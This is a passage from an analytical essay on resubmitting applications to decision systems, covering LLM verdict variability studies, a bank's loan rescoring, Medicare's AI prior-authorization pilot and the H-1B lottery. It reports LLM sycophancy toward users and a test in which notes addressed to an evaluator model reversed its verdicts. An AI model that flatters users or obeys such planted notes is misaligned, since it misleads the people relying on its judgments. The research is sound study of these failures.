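*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can match the overall human rate without varying much on individual cases. It introduces PlurPO, a training method meant to make models less inclined to side with the user in personal advice. The model identifies other people whom the situation affects, writes several replies, and simulates whether each person would accept or veto each one. Training then favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that somebody vetoes.

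On general advice questions, the untrained version of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, endorsed the user's action in 83% of the replies that took a clear side. After training, it did so in 49%, close to the 50% for human replies. Only 282 of the trained model's 1,000 replies took a clear side, so the comparison leaves out most of its answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then asked the trained model the same questions repeatedly, drawing ten replies to each of 250 prompts in every dataset. They measured the chance that two replies to one prompt receive the same verdict:

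$$C_{\text{within}} = \text{average of } \left[p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2\right]$$

where p_i is the model's endorsement rate on prompt i. The result was 0.967 for statements of intent to cause harm, 0.886 for general advice, and 0.757 for posts asking who was at fault in a conflict.

These figures somewhat overstate consistency. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, so a simulated coin should score 0.5, but it scored 0.677 on the advice questions. This is probably because few replies to each question took a clear side, and a handful of tosses can easily all come out the same. Scaling the trained model's disagreement by the factor that brings the coin's score down to 0.5 gives a corrected consistency of about 0.82 for advice and 0.73 for the conflict posts.

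Even after this correction, two replies to the same advice question disagree only about 18% of the time, while replies to two different questions disagree about 49% of the time. The model's overall rate is near 50% mainly because it sides with the user on some questions and against the user on others, rather than deciding each one at random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this an advantage, since they regard arbitrary verdicts as extremely undesirable. They say they are not trying to reproduce the full distribution of human views. They compared the model with people only on overall rates, so their results do not show how people would divide on each question.

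Other attempts to match the human rate failed in the same experiments. Adding five examples of human replies to the prompt left the endorsement rate at 84%. Training the model to prefer replies that took the same side as a human reply raised the rate to 89%. This was further from the human rate, even though the model learned to rank its training examples perfectly.

An operator could use a model like PlurPO's to keep the overall acceptance rate near the human one while giving repeat applicants mostly the same answer. But that would not satisfy distributional pluralism, which applies to each case. On the measure used by Ul Haq and colleagues, seven fresh draws on the running example's application would produce an average flip rate of about 27%, nearly five times Luna's. Current models have low flip rates partly because they lack the variety that designers of pluralistic systems want to add.

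### Requests near the line

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, looked for requests that a model would approve on some runs and deny on others. One team member wrote 310 deliberately borderline requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies, including Steam's rules on game refunds and Airbnb's on cancelled bookings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times at temperature 1. Only 65 requests received both approvals and denials.

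If all 310 requests had a p of 0.3, about 233 of them should have produced mixed results, because four draws at that probability all give the same result only 25% of the time. The writer's judgment of which requests were close calls was therefore a poor predictor of where the model's decisions would vary.

Four decisions are also too few to identify a borderline case reliably. A request with p = 0.05 has a 19% chance of at least one approval in four tries, which would put it in the selected group. Yao and colleagues later ran four new decisions on each of the 65 selected requests and 72 others. Only 42 of the 137 requests got mixed verdicts, so at least 23 of the selected ones got unanimous verdicts the second time. One of the 65 was a request to refund a game after three hours of play, which exceeded the limit for an automatic refund. The model approved it in one of six further tries.

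The requests that got inconsistent decisions differed from model to model. GPT-5.6 Luna decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way in all six tries, whereas about eight would be expected if p were 0.3 for every request. Decisions also depended on a model's settings. On 34 requests under fictional policies, DeepSeek approved 54% when it answered immediately and 25% when it reasoned first.

The variation between runs did not closely match human uncertainty either. Three people judged 40 of the 65 requests independently and then agreed on a consensus. They would have approved 19 and denied 20, and they lacked the information to decide one. The published consensus does not show how often they initially disagreed. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model's approval rate on a request at temperature 1 measures what share of people would approve it.

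### Past decisions shown to the model

The main experiment by Yao and colleagues shows how strongly p can depend on material outside the application. A company might retrieve similar past cases and place them in the prompt to help a model decide consistently. The researchers imitated this with three near-copies of each request, with one to five details changed in each copy. The facts justified approval in some sets and denial in others. The researchers also varied the decisions recorded beside the near-copies, so that these decisions sometimes contradicted the facts.

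| Recorded decisions on the three past cases | DeepSeek's approval rate when their facts justify approval | DeepSeek's approval rate when their facts justify denial |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

When shown no past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the same requests. Past cases recorded as approved raised that rate, and those recorded as denied lowered it. But DeepSeek approved requests less often when the facts of the past cases clearly supported approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model detects what a request lacks by comparison, though strong cases could also simply raise its standard.

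If a refused file enters the record, someone who applies again would face a model whose prompt contains an almost identical case marked as denied. Yao and colleagues found that recorded decisions had an effect of about 43 percentage points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, compared with about 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request. They did not test exact copies, such as an applicant's own refused file, but their results suggest that the second attempt would have a lower p than the first.

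The same mechanism could spread lucky acceptances. If a system accepts a weak application by chance and stores it as an approval, similar weak applications from later applicants become more likely to succeed, as the 73.6% in the table illustrates. In a related test, Yao and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases. The model's decisions on borderline requests shifted by about 18 percentage points in the direction of the errors.

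Retrieving past cases also made verdicts more consistent. The researchers chose requests on which the model's verdicts had varied, but when they repeated a decision with the same correctly recorded past cases, the verdict changed only 14.7% of the time.

### Small edits and different accounts

Even if an operator stores the verdict on a file, applicants can change the file slightly and resubmit it. Ul Haq and colleagues tested such edits by adding one line to the top of a CV that gave a name, gender, ethnicity or region of origin. They then rescored the CV and kept the other candidates' scores fixed.

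Laya always made the same decision about an identical CV, but adding the new line changed its decisions. Between 11.8% and 23.5% of the candidates in its top five dropped out, depending on what the line contained. Lines for the reference groups, such as "Gender: Male", also had this effect, so it was not only a response to minority status. Laya's consistency on identical CVs therefore offers little protection against an applicant who keeps making trivial changes. However, the measure counts only candidates who lost a place, so it does not show how often an edit would bring a refused candidate onto the shortlist.

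With Jev, the added line removed at most 8.2% of the top five, compared with a 2.9% change when the same CVs were rerun unedited. With Luna, the line removed 24.5 to 50.0%, compared with 29.6% for an unedited rerun. Most of Luna's apparent response to an edit could therefore be run-to-run variation. The comparison is only approximate because an unedited rerun gives every candidate a new score, while the edited version changes only one candidate's score.

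Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested models on pairs of posts in which opposing parties describe the same conflict, a larger change than rewording. A model that judged the conflict consistently would not clear both narrators of blame. Before training, the models cleared both in 62.9% of pairs, and PlurPO reduced this to 26.6%. Applications are also written by an interested party, so a more sympathetic description of the same circumstances could raise p without adding any relevant facts.

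### Why a revised application may succeed

Revision can improve an application's merits as well as its wording. In the game refund case, the policy guaranteed refunds for less than two hours of play, and the near-copies that justified approval had playing times between 40 minutes and an hour and a half. On the fictional policies, Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek write 379 variants of requests that should clearly succeed or clearly fail. The model decided each variant twice, and 288 came out as intended both times. A relevant change in the facts can therefore turn an uncertain case into a fairly settled one. Real applicants cannot reduce the hours they have already played, but they can sometimes supply missing evidence.

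An applicant can also adapt to the reviewer without improving the application. Subramanian tested an extreme version, in which the wrong answer in a pair included a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed no more than 4.7% of correct verdicts for five of the fourteen decision models, but between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine. It reversed 23.3% for a version of Jev slightly later than the one in the CV study. The CV study found almost no variation in Jev's verdicts on identical CVs, so stability on reruns is weak evidence of resistance to manipulation.

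Subtler changes can also work. In another of Subramanian's tests, thirteen of the fourteen decision models were 15 to 33 percentage points less accurate when the worse answer was also the more elaborate one. Jev lost about 13 points. Applicants who learned that a model favored elaborate answers could benefit from adding details irrelevant to their eligibility.

They could also write many versions and submit whichever one a copy of the reviewing model preferred. In a similar selection problem in Subramanian's work, a model scores sixteen answers to a question and chooses the highest. On questions with a single correct answer, GPT-5.6 chose a wrong answer about 26% of the time without reasoning and about 9% of the time with reasoning. The version that a reviewer scores highest is often good, but the score alone does not establish this.

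A revised application also gets a new draw, so a later acceptance does not by itself show that the revision helped. Suppose refused applicants revise their files and resubmit them, and the share accepted at least once rises from 30% after the first round to 51% after the second and 66% after the third. Unchanged files would produce the same figures if each had a 0.3 chance of acceptance on every independent draw. If that chance instead varied across files according to a Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution, unchanged files would still reach 46% by the third round.

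To separate these causes, an experiment needs to send unchanged files through the same number of rounds. Write A_1 for the share accepted in the first round, and U and R for the shares accepted by the last round among unchanged and revised files. The total increase is then

$$R - A_1 = (U - A_1) + (R - U)$$

The first part comes from new draws and the second from revision. Ul Haq and colleagues used this kind of control when they compared edited CVs with reruns of the originals. But none of the experiments described here follows refused applicants through several rounds of revision alongside an unchanged group.

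The difference R − U still includes both improvements to the applications and adaptation to the reviewer. One way to separate them is to have people compare the original and revised files without knowing which is which. If the human acceptance rate rises along with the model's, the revisions probably improved the case. If only the model's rate rises, adaptation is more likely. Using a second model for this comparison would be cheaper, but the shared errors found by Rao and Callison-Burch make it a weak substitute, because a revision that exploits one model's mistake may well work on the other.

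## Field data: repeated scoring in a bank and repeated requests in Medicare

When an applicant revises a file and then succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the case improved or the revision merely suited the reviewer. Lenders eventually find out, because borrowers repay or default. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied default records from a large European bank whose staff could rescore a loan application as often as they liked. Since January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, has used technology companies in six states to review requests for certain treatments, and doctors there can resubmit a refused request without limit. Neither institution intended its decisions to be random, so both cases mainly concern resubmission.

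### How the bank scored a loan

The bank rated every consumer loan application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). Its software combined five scores: one from an outside credit bureau, one for personal characteristics such as age, one for the customer's account, one for earlier loans, and a financial score calculated from income, costs, assets and liabilities. A loan officer typed in the figures and requested a rating. Until the end of 2008, the system rejected any application rated worse than 14. On 1 January 2009, management tightened the cut-off to 11 in response to the financial crisis.

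Officers could change a figure and ask for a new rating, but they could not overrule a rejection or add a personal impression of the customer. Berg and colleagues call each request for a rating a scoring trial. Between May 2008 and June 2010, 5,634 officers ran 442,255 trials on 242,011 applications, an average of 1.83 each. At least half of the applications had one trial, and one had 69.

The bank gave its officers good reason to retry. They could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether borrowers repaid. Getting a loan over the cut-off was worth about 20 times as much in fees as improving an accepted loan's rating by one notch. Managers ranked the officers at least weekly and left the sales targets unchanged when they tightened the cut-off. Officers who entered false figures ran some risk, because the bank later checked the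 documents for a random sample of loans. But its official systems kept only the last trial, and officers generally did not know that one risk-management system archived them all.

Berg and colleagues give an example from 4 May 2009. An officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with €23,000 of debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one notch short of the cutoff. Raising the income to €1,950 made no difference, but cutting the debts to €10,000 changed the rating to 11. The officer then turned the application down manually, changed the debts to €19,000, got another 12, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The whole process took 13 minutes. The two trials with debts of €10,000 used the same figures and got the same rating, as one would expect from a fixed formula.

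### What officers did after a rejection

According to the bank's figures for each rating, applications that passed on the first trial averaged 1.68 trials, while those that failed it averaged 2.71, or 62% more. Berg and colleagues report 48%, but 0.48 is the coefficient from a model of the logarithm of the number of trials, which corresponds to 62% more trials (e^0.48 ≈ 1.62). When they allow for differences between customers, loans and officers, the coefficient falls to between 0.275 and 0.313, or 32 to 37% more trials.

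Weaker customers might have messier finances that take longer to enter correctly. To separate this from the effect of rejection, Berg and colleagues use a regression-discontinuity design. They fit one curve to the number of trials for applications that passed at first and another for those that failed, then measure the gap between the curves at the cut-off. Creditworthiness changes gradually across the cut-off, so a sudden jump in trials suggests that the rejection itself caused it. The estimated jump is 29 to 43%, depending on the period and the type of curve. The method would mislead if officers had already adjusted their first entries to pass, but a standard test found no sign of this.

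The ratings come in whole notches, so even the nearest applications on either side of the cut-off differ somewhat. The change of cut-off gives a cleaner comparison because the same rating passed in 2008 and failed in 2009.

| First rating | Average trials with cut-off at 14 | Average trials with cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
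| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

When the worst passing rating moved from 14 to 11, officers ran 0.83 more trials per application first rated 12, which now failed. They ran fewer trials on applications first rated 15, which failed under both cutoffs. A 15 was now four notches from passing instead of one, so another attempt was less likely to succeed. Officers evidently weighed the chance of success against the effort, much as the model predicts for an applicant deciding whether to try again.

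Of the roughly 35,400 applications that failed on the first trial, about 16% had passed by the last one, compared with the 30% that would have passed after a single further draw at p = 0.3 in the running example. Officers could not easily alter a credit bureau's score or a customer's account history, and only the financial score improved much between the first and last trials. Officers also ran fewer trials for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on records the bank already held.

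### Whether the revised applications deserved to pass

Some of the new figures must have corrected honest mistakes. Berg and colleagues reason that if they all did, the number of trials should not predict who defaults. They therefore compared loans with the same final rating but different numbers of trials.

| Final rating | Cut-off at the time | Defaults within a year, one or two trials | Defaults within a year, more than two trials |
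|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 11 | 14 | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 11 | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| All accepted loans | 14 | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| All accepted loans | 11 | 2.3% | 3.7% |

Within a single rating, the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level only at the cut-off, which was 14 in the first period and 11 in the second. Loans at the cut-off are the ones that might have been rejected without extra trials. Across all accepted loans, after adjusting for other differences, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of trials, from 1 to 2.63, was associated with a rise of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in the default rate. That is 12 to 16% of the average rate of 2.49%.

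Other results also point to manipulation. The first rating predicted defaults, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not. Defaults were more common when officers ran the trials in quick succession and when they had reduced the customer's stated debts or costs. Officers could reduce these by leaving something out, whereas inventing income or assets would have required supporting documents. In the published article, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) conclude that manipulation was widespread among officers and that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

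Part of this pattern could arise without anyone lying. Suppose an officer rechecks the figures only after a rejection and stops as soon as the loan passes. The officer will tend to find the mistakes that hurt the customer and leave the ones that helped. Loans that pass on the third trial will then have ratings that are too good on average, even though every correction was true. Honest rechecking could hardly explain the €10,000 in the example, which the officer replaced with €19,000 and then restored less than a minute later. But an operator who wants to stop overrated cases from passing would have to deal with honest one-sided corrections as well as false ones.

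### What the bank can and cannot show about random verdicts

Repeated applications can be harmful even when the decision-maker is not random. The bank's formula always returned the same rating for the same figures, so the gains from repeated applications came entirely from revision and not from new draws. Storing the first rating for each file and reusing it would not have prevented these gains, because the officers changed the files.

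To get a different result, the bank's officers had to find a figure to alter, and a false one could get them into trouble. If the same file could have gotten a different result each time, they could have resubmitted honest figures repeatedly, and the later document checks would have found nothing wrong. That would probably have led to more retries, but the study's records don't allow an estimate of how many more.

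The people who retried were also bank employees who were paid for approvals and used the scoring system daily. A customer applying alone would not know which figure mattered and might give up after one refusal. The users of an AI decision-maker most like these employees would be brokers or consultants who submit many applications and earn a fee for each success.

### Medicare's reviews and the right to resubmit

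Original Medicare, the part of Medicare that the government runs directly, has mostly paid for treatment without requiring permission beforehand. Private insurers more often require prior authorization, meaning that a doctor must show that a treatment qualifies for coverage before providing it. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model tests prior authorization in Original Medicare for a limited list of services, including steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. It began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and the government plans to run it through 2031.

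The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) hired six companies to review the requests using tools such as machine learning. A company normally has three days to decide. Doctors can provide the treatment without a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), a doctor whose request is refused has "unlimited opportunities to resubmit the request" as long as nobody has yet provided or billed for the treatment. When resubmitting, the doctor can also ask for a peer-to-peer review, a discussion of the case with a clinician. The request form has to state whether it is a first request or a resubmission, so the companies can tell which cases are resubmissions.

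CMS presents unlimited resubmission as a safeguard against wrong refusals. The practical reason to allow it is that a first request can easily lack a document. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* asks doctors for documents including recent visit notes, relevant test results, treatment history and current treatment plans. Documents can also get lost after the doctor has sent them. CGS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, a guide from the contractor that handles Medicare claims in Ohio, warns that a claim may be denied for missing records if the doctor uses the wrong cover sheet. If each patient had only one request, as each person now has only one draw in the H-1B visa lottery, such a mistake could deprive a patient of a treatment that Medicare covers. There seems to be no public figure for how many first requests lack documents, so it is unclear how much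 of the demand for resubmission this explains. Whether a patient is owed another chance when nothing was missing is an ethical question.

### Refusals get a second look and approvals do not

Under the rules, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, but the requirement "does not apply to affirmations". CMS says it wants to move towards automatic approvals wherever possible. Humata Health reviews requests in Oklahoma. Its chief executive said in KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors get an "immediate yes" in 88% of the cases where the clinical data supports approval.

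To see what this asymmetry does to repeated requests, write a for the chance that the software approves a request by itself, and h for the chance that the clinician approves one that the software did not. If every submission were independent of the earlier ones, the chance of at least one approval in n submissions would be

$$P_n = 1 - \left[(1-a)(1-h)\right]^n$$

The clinician never sees requests that the software approves, so clinician review can raise the chance of approval but cannot lower it. Suppose the software has a 5% chance of approving a request that does not meet Medicare's criteria. Even if the clinician would always refuse it, the request has a 23% chance of at least one approval in five submissions and a 40% chance in ten. The design guards against wrong refusals and leaves wrong approvals to later checks. CMS audits the company's decisions, and because an approval is provisional,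 the eventual claim must still meet Medicare's requirements.

These percentages depend on the software giving different answers to the same request. If it always gives the same answer, an unchanged request that fails once will go to a clinician every time, and the result can change only if another clinician decides differently or the same one has a change of mind. The submissions may also not be independent, since a clinician who sees that a request is a resubmission may look up the earlier refusal.

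No public evidence has emerged that the WISeR tools give different answers to identical requests. CMS's description of the permitted technology includes "algorithmic decision logic" as well as AI, and a system of fixed rules would not vary at all. The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell says that hospitals in Washington find refusals often inconsistent with clinical criteria. That complaint is about accuracy, and a system that makes the same mistake every time could cause it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained about 1,000 pages of records by suing the government. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes contracts, status reports and complaints that point to widespread delays and denials. The records may contain more about how the tools behave, but running the same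 files through each tool twice would test for varying answers more directly.

### Who gains from a refusal

The bank paid its officers for approvals, but CMS gives the WISeR companies an incentive to refuse requests by paying them a share of what Medicare saves when they do. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets rules to limit this incentive. A company earns nothing for a refusal that it later reverses on resubmission or that the doctor overturns on appeal. It can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times it refuses the request, and it must cover the cost of every review. CMS can also reduce a company's payments or end its contract if audits find too many inaccurate decisions.

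These rules remove the profit from a wrong refusal only if the doctor comes back. Let B be the payment for a refusal that stands, c the cost of one further review, and f the share of wrongly refused requests that doctors resubmit successfully. Compared with approving the request at once, a wrong refusal earns the company on average

$$(1-f)B - fc$$

which is positive whenever f is less than B/(B + c). If a lasting refusal pays $200 and a further review costs $30 (figures chosen only for illustration), wrong refusals remain profitable unless at least 87% of them come back and succeed. Audit penalties would lower that threshold. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used to Deny Medicare Patients Care*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, reports that CMS's own actuary saw "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". The newsletter opposes the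 program and reports the warning second-hand, but the arithmetic supports the concern.

Persistent doctors can create the opposite pressure, to approve requests. With the same figures, seven resubmissions of a request cost the company $210, more than it can earn by refusing. A company that expected a doctor to keep resubmitting might find it cheaper to approve a weak request, even if its software gave the same answer every time. The audits are supposed to prevent this too, since they check whether decisions match Medicare's criteria.

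How many doctors resubmit requests depends partly on how much work it takes. Virtix Health, the company that reviews requests in Washington, announced in its *July WISeR Updates* (2026) that its website now fills in the details of the earlier case when a doctor resubmits. Doctors can also copy a case with fewer limits on what they may change, which the company recommends for second procedures and for correcting cases that it dismissed as outside the program. Both features save honest doctors retyping, but they also make it easier to send in the same request or a slightly altered one.

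Repeated requests also take time. At three days per decision, ten attempts in a row would take a month. In the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, in which procedures that used to be completed within about two weeks needed four to eight weeks just to win approval. For a patient in pain, such a delay may deter a second request more than any fee would.

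### Approval rates and missing data

The most informative published figures come from Texas. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that about 62% of requests there are approved on first submission and 84% after physician review. If both figures describe the same set of requests, about 58% of those not approved at first were eventually approved (22 of every 38). But the article does not specify whether these later approvals came from the required clinician's check, resubmissions with new documents, or both, so the 84% is not a resubmission rate and can't be used to estimate how an unchanged request would do on a second try.

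CMS could know more, because its rules allow it to require companies to report how many requests are resubmitted and how often they reverse a refusal on review. Journalists reporting for Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* asked the companies that review requests in Oklahoma and Texas about refusal rates, and the companies referred them to CMS. Democrats in Congress asked the agency for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). Even a published resubmission rate would be hard to interpret unless CMS also recorded whether the documents had changed.

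The program also exempts doctors from the companies' review if their requests are usually approved. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) gives the threshold as a 90% approval rate on at least ten requests, while Virtix Health put it at 80% in July and said that an exemption lasts a year. If a doctor submits ten requests and each has an independent 62% chance of approval, the doctor has a 6% chance of reaching the 90% threshold by luck and a 20% chance of reaching 80%. A doctor who became exempt this way would not need to resubmit anything while the exemption lasted.

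Approval rates don't count the requests that doctors never send. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarizes a research letter in which Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. From January to June 2026, monthly visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level, and visits for the other services fell by 19.5%. Refusals, delays and doctors' decisions not to request approval could all have contributed. Neprash says the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Without that information, a high approval rate is not enough to show that the program treats patients well.

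### Legal status

The program has continued, but Hanson reports that between January and March 2026 CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of denials. New Jersey's contractor, for example, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The company said it had since resolved most of the causes.

In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that CMS should have sent Congress the notice that created WISeR before the notice took effect. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO (2026) rejected this argument, partly because the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. The regional contractors that used to decide those claims now have to follow the companies' decisions.

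The National Law Review reported at the end of June that no court had suspended WISeR. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the program in June, but that bill stalled. Congress then passed a temporary spending law that left the program in place, and it was still running in November 2026. The temporary law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to cut off the program's funding.

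## A before-and-after comparison: the H-1B visa lottery moves to one draw per person

Doctors in the Medicare program can resubmit a refused request without limit. In 2024, by contrast, the American government stopped extra entries from improving a worker's chances in its lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign workers for jobs that need specialized, degree-level knowledge. For several years before that, employers could give a worker extra draws for $10 each. Extra entries are still allowed. A government agency runs the lottery without AI, but the change allows a before-and-after comparison.

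Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with an American master's degree or higher. Since 2020, employers have had to register each worker online before applying. If there are too many registrations, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) draws the winners at random, and only their employers can file a petition, the full application that officials then examine. USCIS does not judge a registration on its merits. Each lottery takes place in the March before the fiscal year begins, so the fiscal 2025 lottery was in March 2024.

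### What an extra ticket was worth

Under the old rule, each registration was a separate entry in the lottery. An employer could register a worker only once, but any number of employers could register the same worker. If each entry had a 25% chance of selection, a worker with four entries had about a 68% chance of being selected (1 − 0.75⁴). The same formula applies to repeated fresh draws, except that here the tries were made at the same time instead of one after another.

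The assumed 25% is close to the real rate. USCIS selected 188,400 of the 758,994 eligible registrations for fiscal 2024, or 24.8%. The Department of Homeland Security (2024), which oversees USCIS, mentions in its rule changing the lottery that one individual had more than 80 registrations in fiscal 2023. With a 25% chance for each registration, a person with 80 would have less than one chance in a billion of not being selected.

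Because the number of visas is fixed, extra registrations mainly took places from other people. About 96,000 people had several registrations for fiscal 2024, averaging 4.3 each. If each of them had the average number, they would have made up 22% of the people in the lottery and about 44% of those selected. A more uneven spread would lower the second figure. On the same assumption, USCIS's 188,400 selections covered only about 154,000 different people. If USCIS had given everyone one draw and selected that many people, each would have had about a 35% chance. Other people's extra registrations therefore lowered the chance of someone with one registration by about ten percentage points.

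Since the fiscal 2025 lottery, USCIS has selected people instead of registrations. Each worker enters the draw once, however many employers register them. If USCIS selects the worker, every employer that registered them can file a petition. A second job offer no longer improves the worker's odds, but a selected worker can still choose between the employers. The Department of Homeland Security expected this choice to give some workers more bargaining power.

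The limit of one draw per person applies to each year's lottery separately. A worker who isn't selected can enter again the next March, and entering three lotteries with a 25% chance in each gives a 58% chance of being selected at least once. Foreign graduates working in the United States on temporary permission may not be able to stay for three lotteries, so some people still get more draws than others.

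### What happened to the registrations

WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics* reproduces the agency's yearly figures. The table combines them with the number of people in each lottery, using the department's rule for the 2021 to 2023 counts and USCIS for the 2024 and 2025 counts.

| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | Registrations for people with several | Their share of the total | People | Registrations per person |
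|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 | 10.4% | 253,331 | 1.08 |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 | 29.9% | 235,720 | 1.31 |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 | 34.8% | 357,222 | 1.35 |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | 53.9% | about 446,000 | 1.70 |
| 2025 (new rule) | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10.1% | about 442,000 | 1.06 |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2.3% | about 340,000 | 1.01 |

The last column includes ineligible registrations for 2021 to 2023 because the department's count of people includes them. The 2026 number of people follows from the other figures, since 336,153 people had one registration and the remaining 7,828 registrations, at two or more per person, could cover at most 3,914 more people.

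Multiple registrations for the same person took a few years to become common. In the first year of online registration, there were 1.08 registrations per person. By the fourth year there were 1.70, and more than half of all registrations were for people with more than one.

Under the new rule, registrations for people who had more than one fell by 88% in one year, while the number of people in the lottery fell by about 1%. A general drop in demand for foreign workers would have reduced both substantially. The number of people with exactly one registration rose by about 73,000, as would happen if many workers stopped collecting extra registrations.

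The drop was much larger than the department had forecast. The department expected 73,501 fewer registrations a year, the average number beyond one per person in fiscal 2021 to 2023. It left out 2024 because it did not yet have a verified count of people for that year. By the table's figures, these extra registrations fell from about 313,000 in 2024 to 28,000 in 2025.

USCIS selected 28.7% of registrations for fiscal 2025. That is also roughly each person's chance of selection, because selecting a person now selects all of their registrations. The chance therefore rose from about 25% to 29% for someone with one registration and fell from 68% to 29% for someone with four. The gain for people with one registration was modest partly because USCIS made about 53,000 fewer selections than the year before.

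### How much of the fall the rule explains

USCIS was also investigating fraud during this period. Employers had to declare, under penalty of perjury, that a registration reflected a real job offer and that they had not worked with others to unfairly improve a worker's chances. By the time the department issued the rule, USCIS had conducted what the department calls extensive investigations, denied and revoked petitions, and referred cases for prosecution. Some employers may have stopped coordinating their registrations because they feared being caught.

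The stable number of people in the lottery does not rule this out. Companies that had coordinated to register the same worker could have switched to having only one of them do so, which would reduce registrations without reducing the number of people. The new rule applied to everyone at once, so no group faced the investigations under the old lottery. If USCIS had first used the new draw only for the 20,000 advanced-degree visas, the two groups would have allowed at least a rough comparison.

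The rule still seems likely to have caused much of the fall. An investigation makes an extra registration riskier, but the rule removed the reason to want one, even for someone sure of not being caught. The registration fee was still $10 in March 2024, so a higher fee cannot explain that year's drop. The share of registrations that were for people with more than one also returned almost exactly to its 2021 level of about 10%. Some of these were probably real competing job offers, since each employer needs its own registration to file a petition.

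Other changes make the next year's fall harder to interpret. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes a "sharp decline" in registrations for people with more than one, from 47,314 to 7,828. But the fee had risen to $215 by then, as Caribbean National Weekly's *USCIS announces H-1B registration dates for FY 2026* reports. The number of people registered also fell, by about 23%, even though the one-draw rule had already been in force the year before. (WSM Immigration gives 20.5%, which matches the fall in people with exactly one registration.) According to Gujarat Samachar's *US data shows 26.9% drop in H1-B visa registrations* (2026), USCIS credited both the new selection process and stronger anti-fraud measures. The same article puts the number of employers at about 57,600, up from 52,700. The average employer therefore went from roughly nine registrations to six, which fits a higher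 fee better than a rule about duplicates.

### Tying a draw to a passport

To give each person one draw, USCIS has to recognise when two registrations are for the same person. The Department of Homeland Security therefore requires the number, issuing country and expiry date of the worker's passport or other travel document. A worker can be registered under only one document, and the employer has to submit evidence of the same document with the petition.

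The department first proposed to accept only passports. Commenters objected that stateless people and many refugees cannot get them, so the final rule also allows any other travel document the worker intends to use to enter the United States. The department rejected driving licences, local identity cards and work-permit numbers because one person could have several and use each to get another draw.

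Other commenters worried that people with two nationalities would register under two passports. The department replied that USCIS would also compare names, dates of birth and countries of birth, and could cancel registrations and deny or revoke petitions if it found the same person under different documents. A person who escapes detection is counted as two people with one registration each, so the statistics cannot show how common this is. However, the number of people counted fell slightly in the rule's first year, which suggests that the practice was not widespread that year.

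Some suggested stronger checks, such as photographs with face recognition or other biometric data. The department judged that collecting biometrics from everyone before registration would be unworkable for USCIS and burdensome for applicants, especially those abroad. It also rejected Social Security numbers, because people who have never worked in the United States usually do not have one.

Commenters asked for an explicit exception for harmless typing errors in a worker's details. The department declined, partly because someone could use a supposed mistake to make one worker look like two. Officials can still accept an explanation for a mismatch, such as a name change after marriage or a renewed passport.

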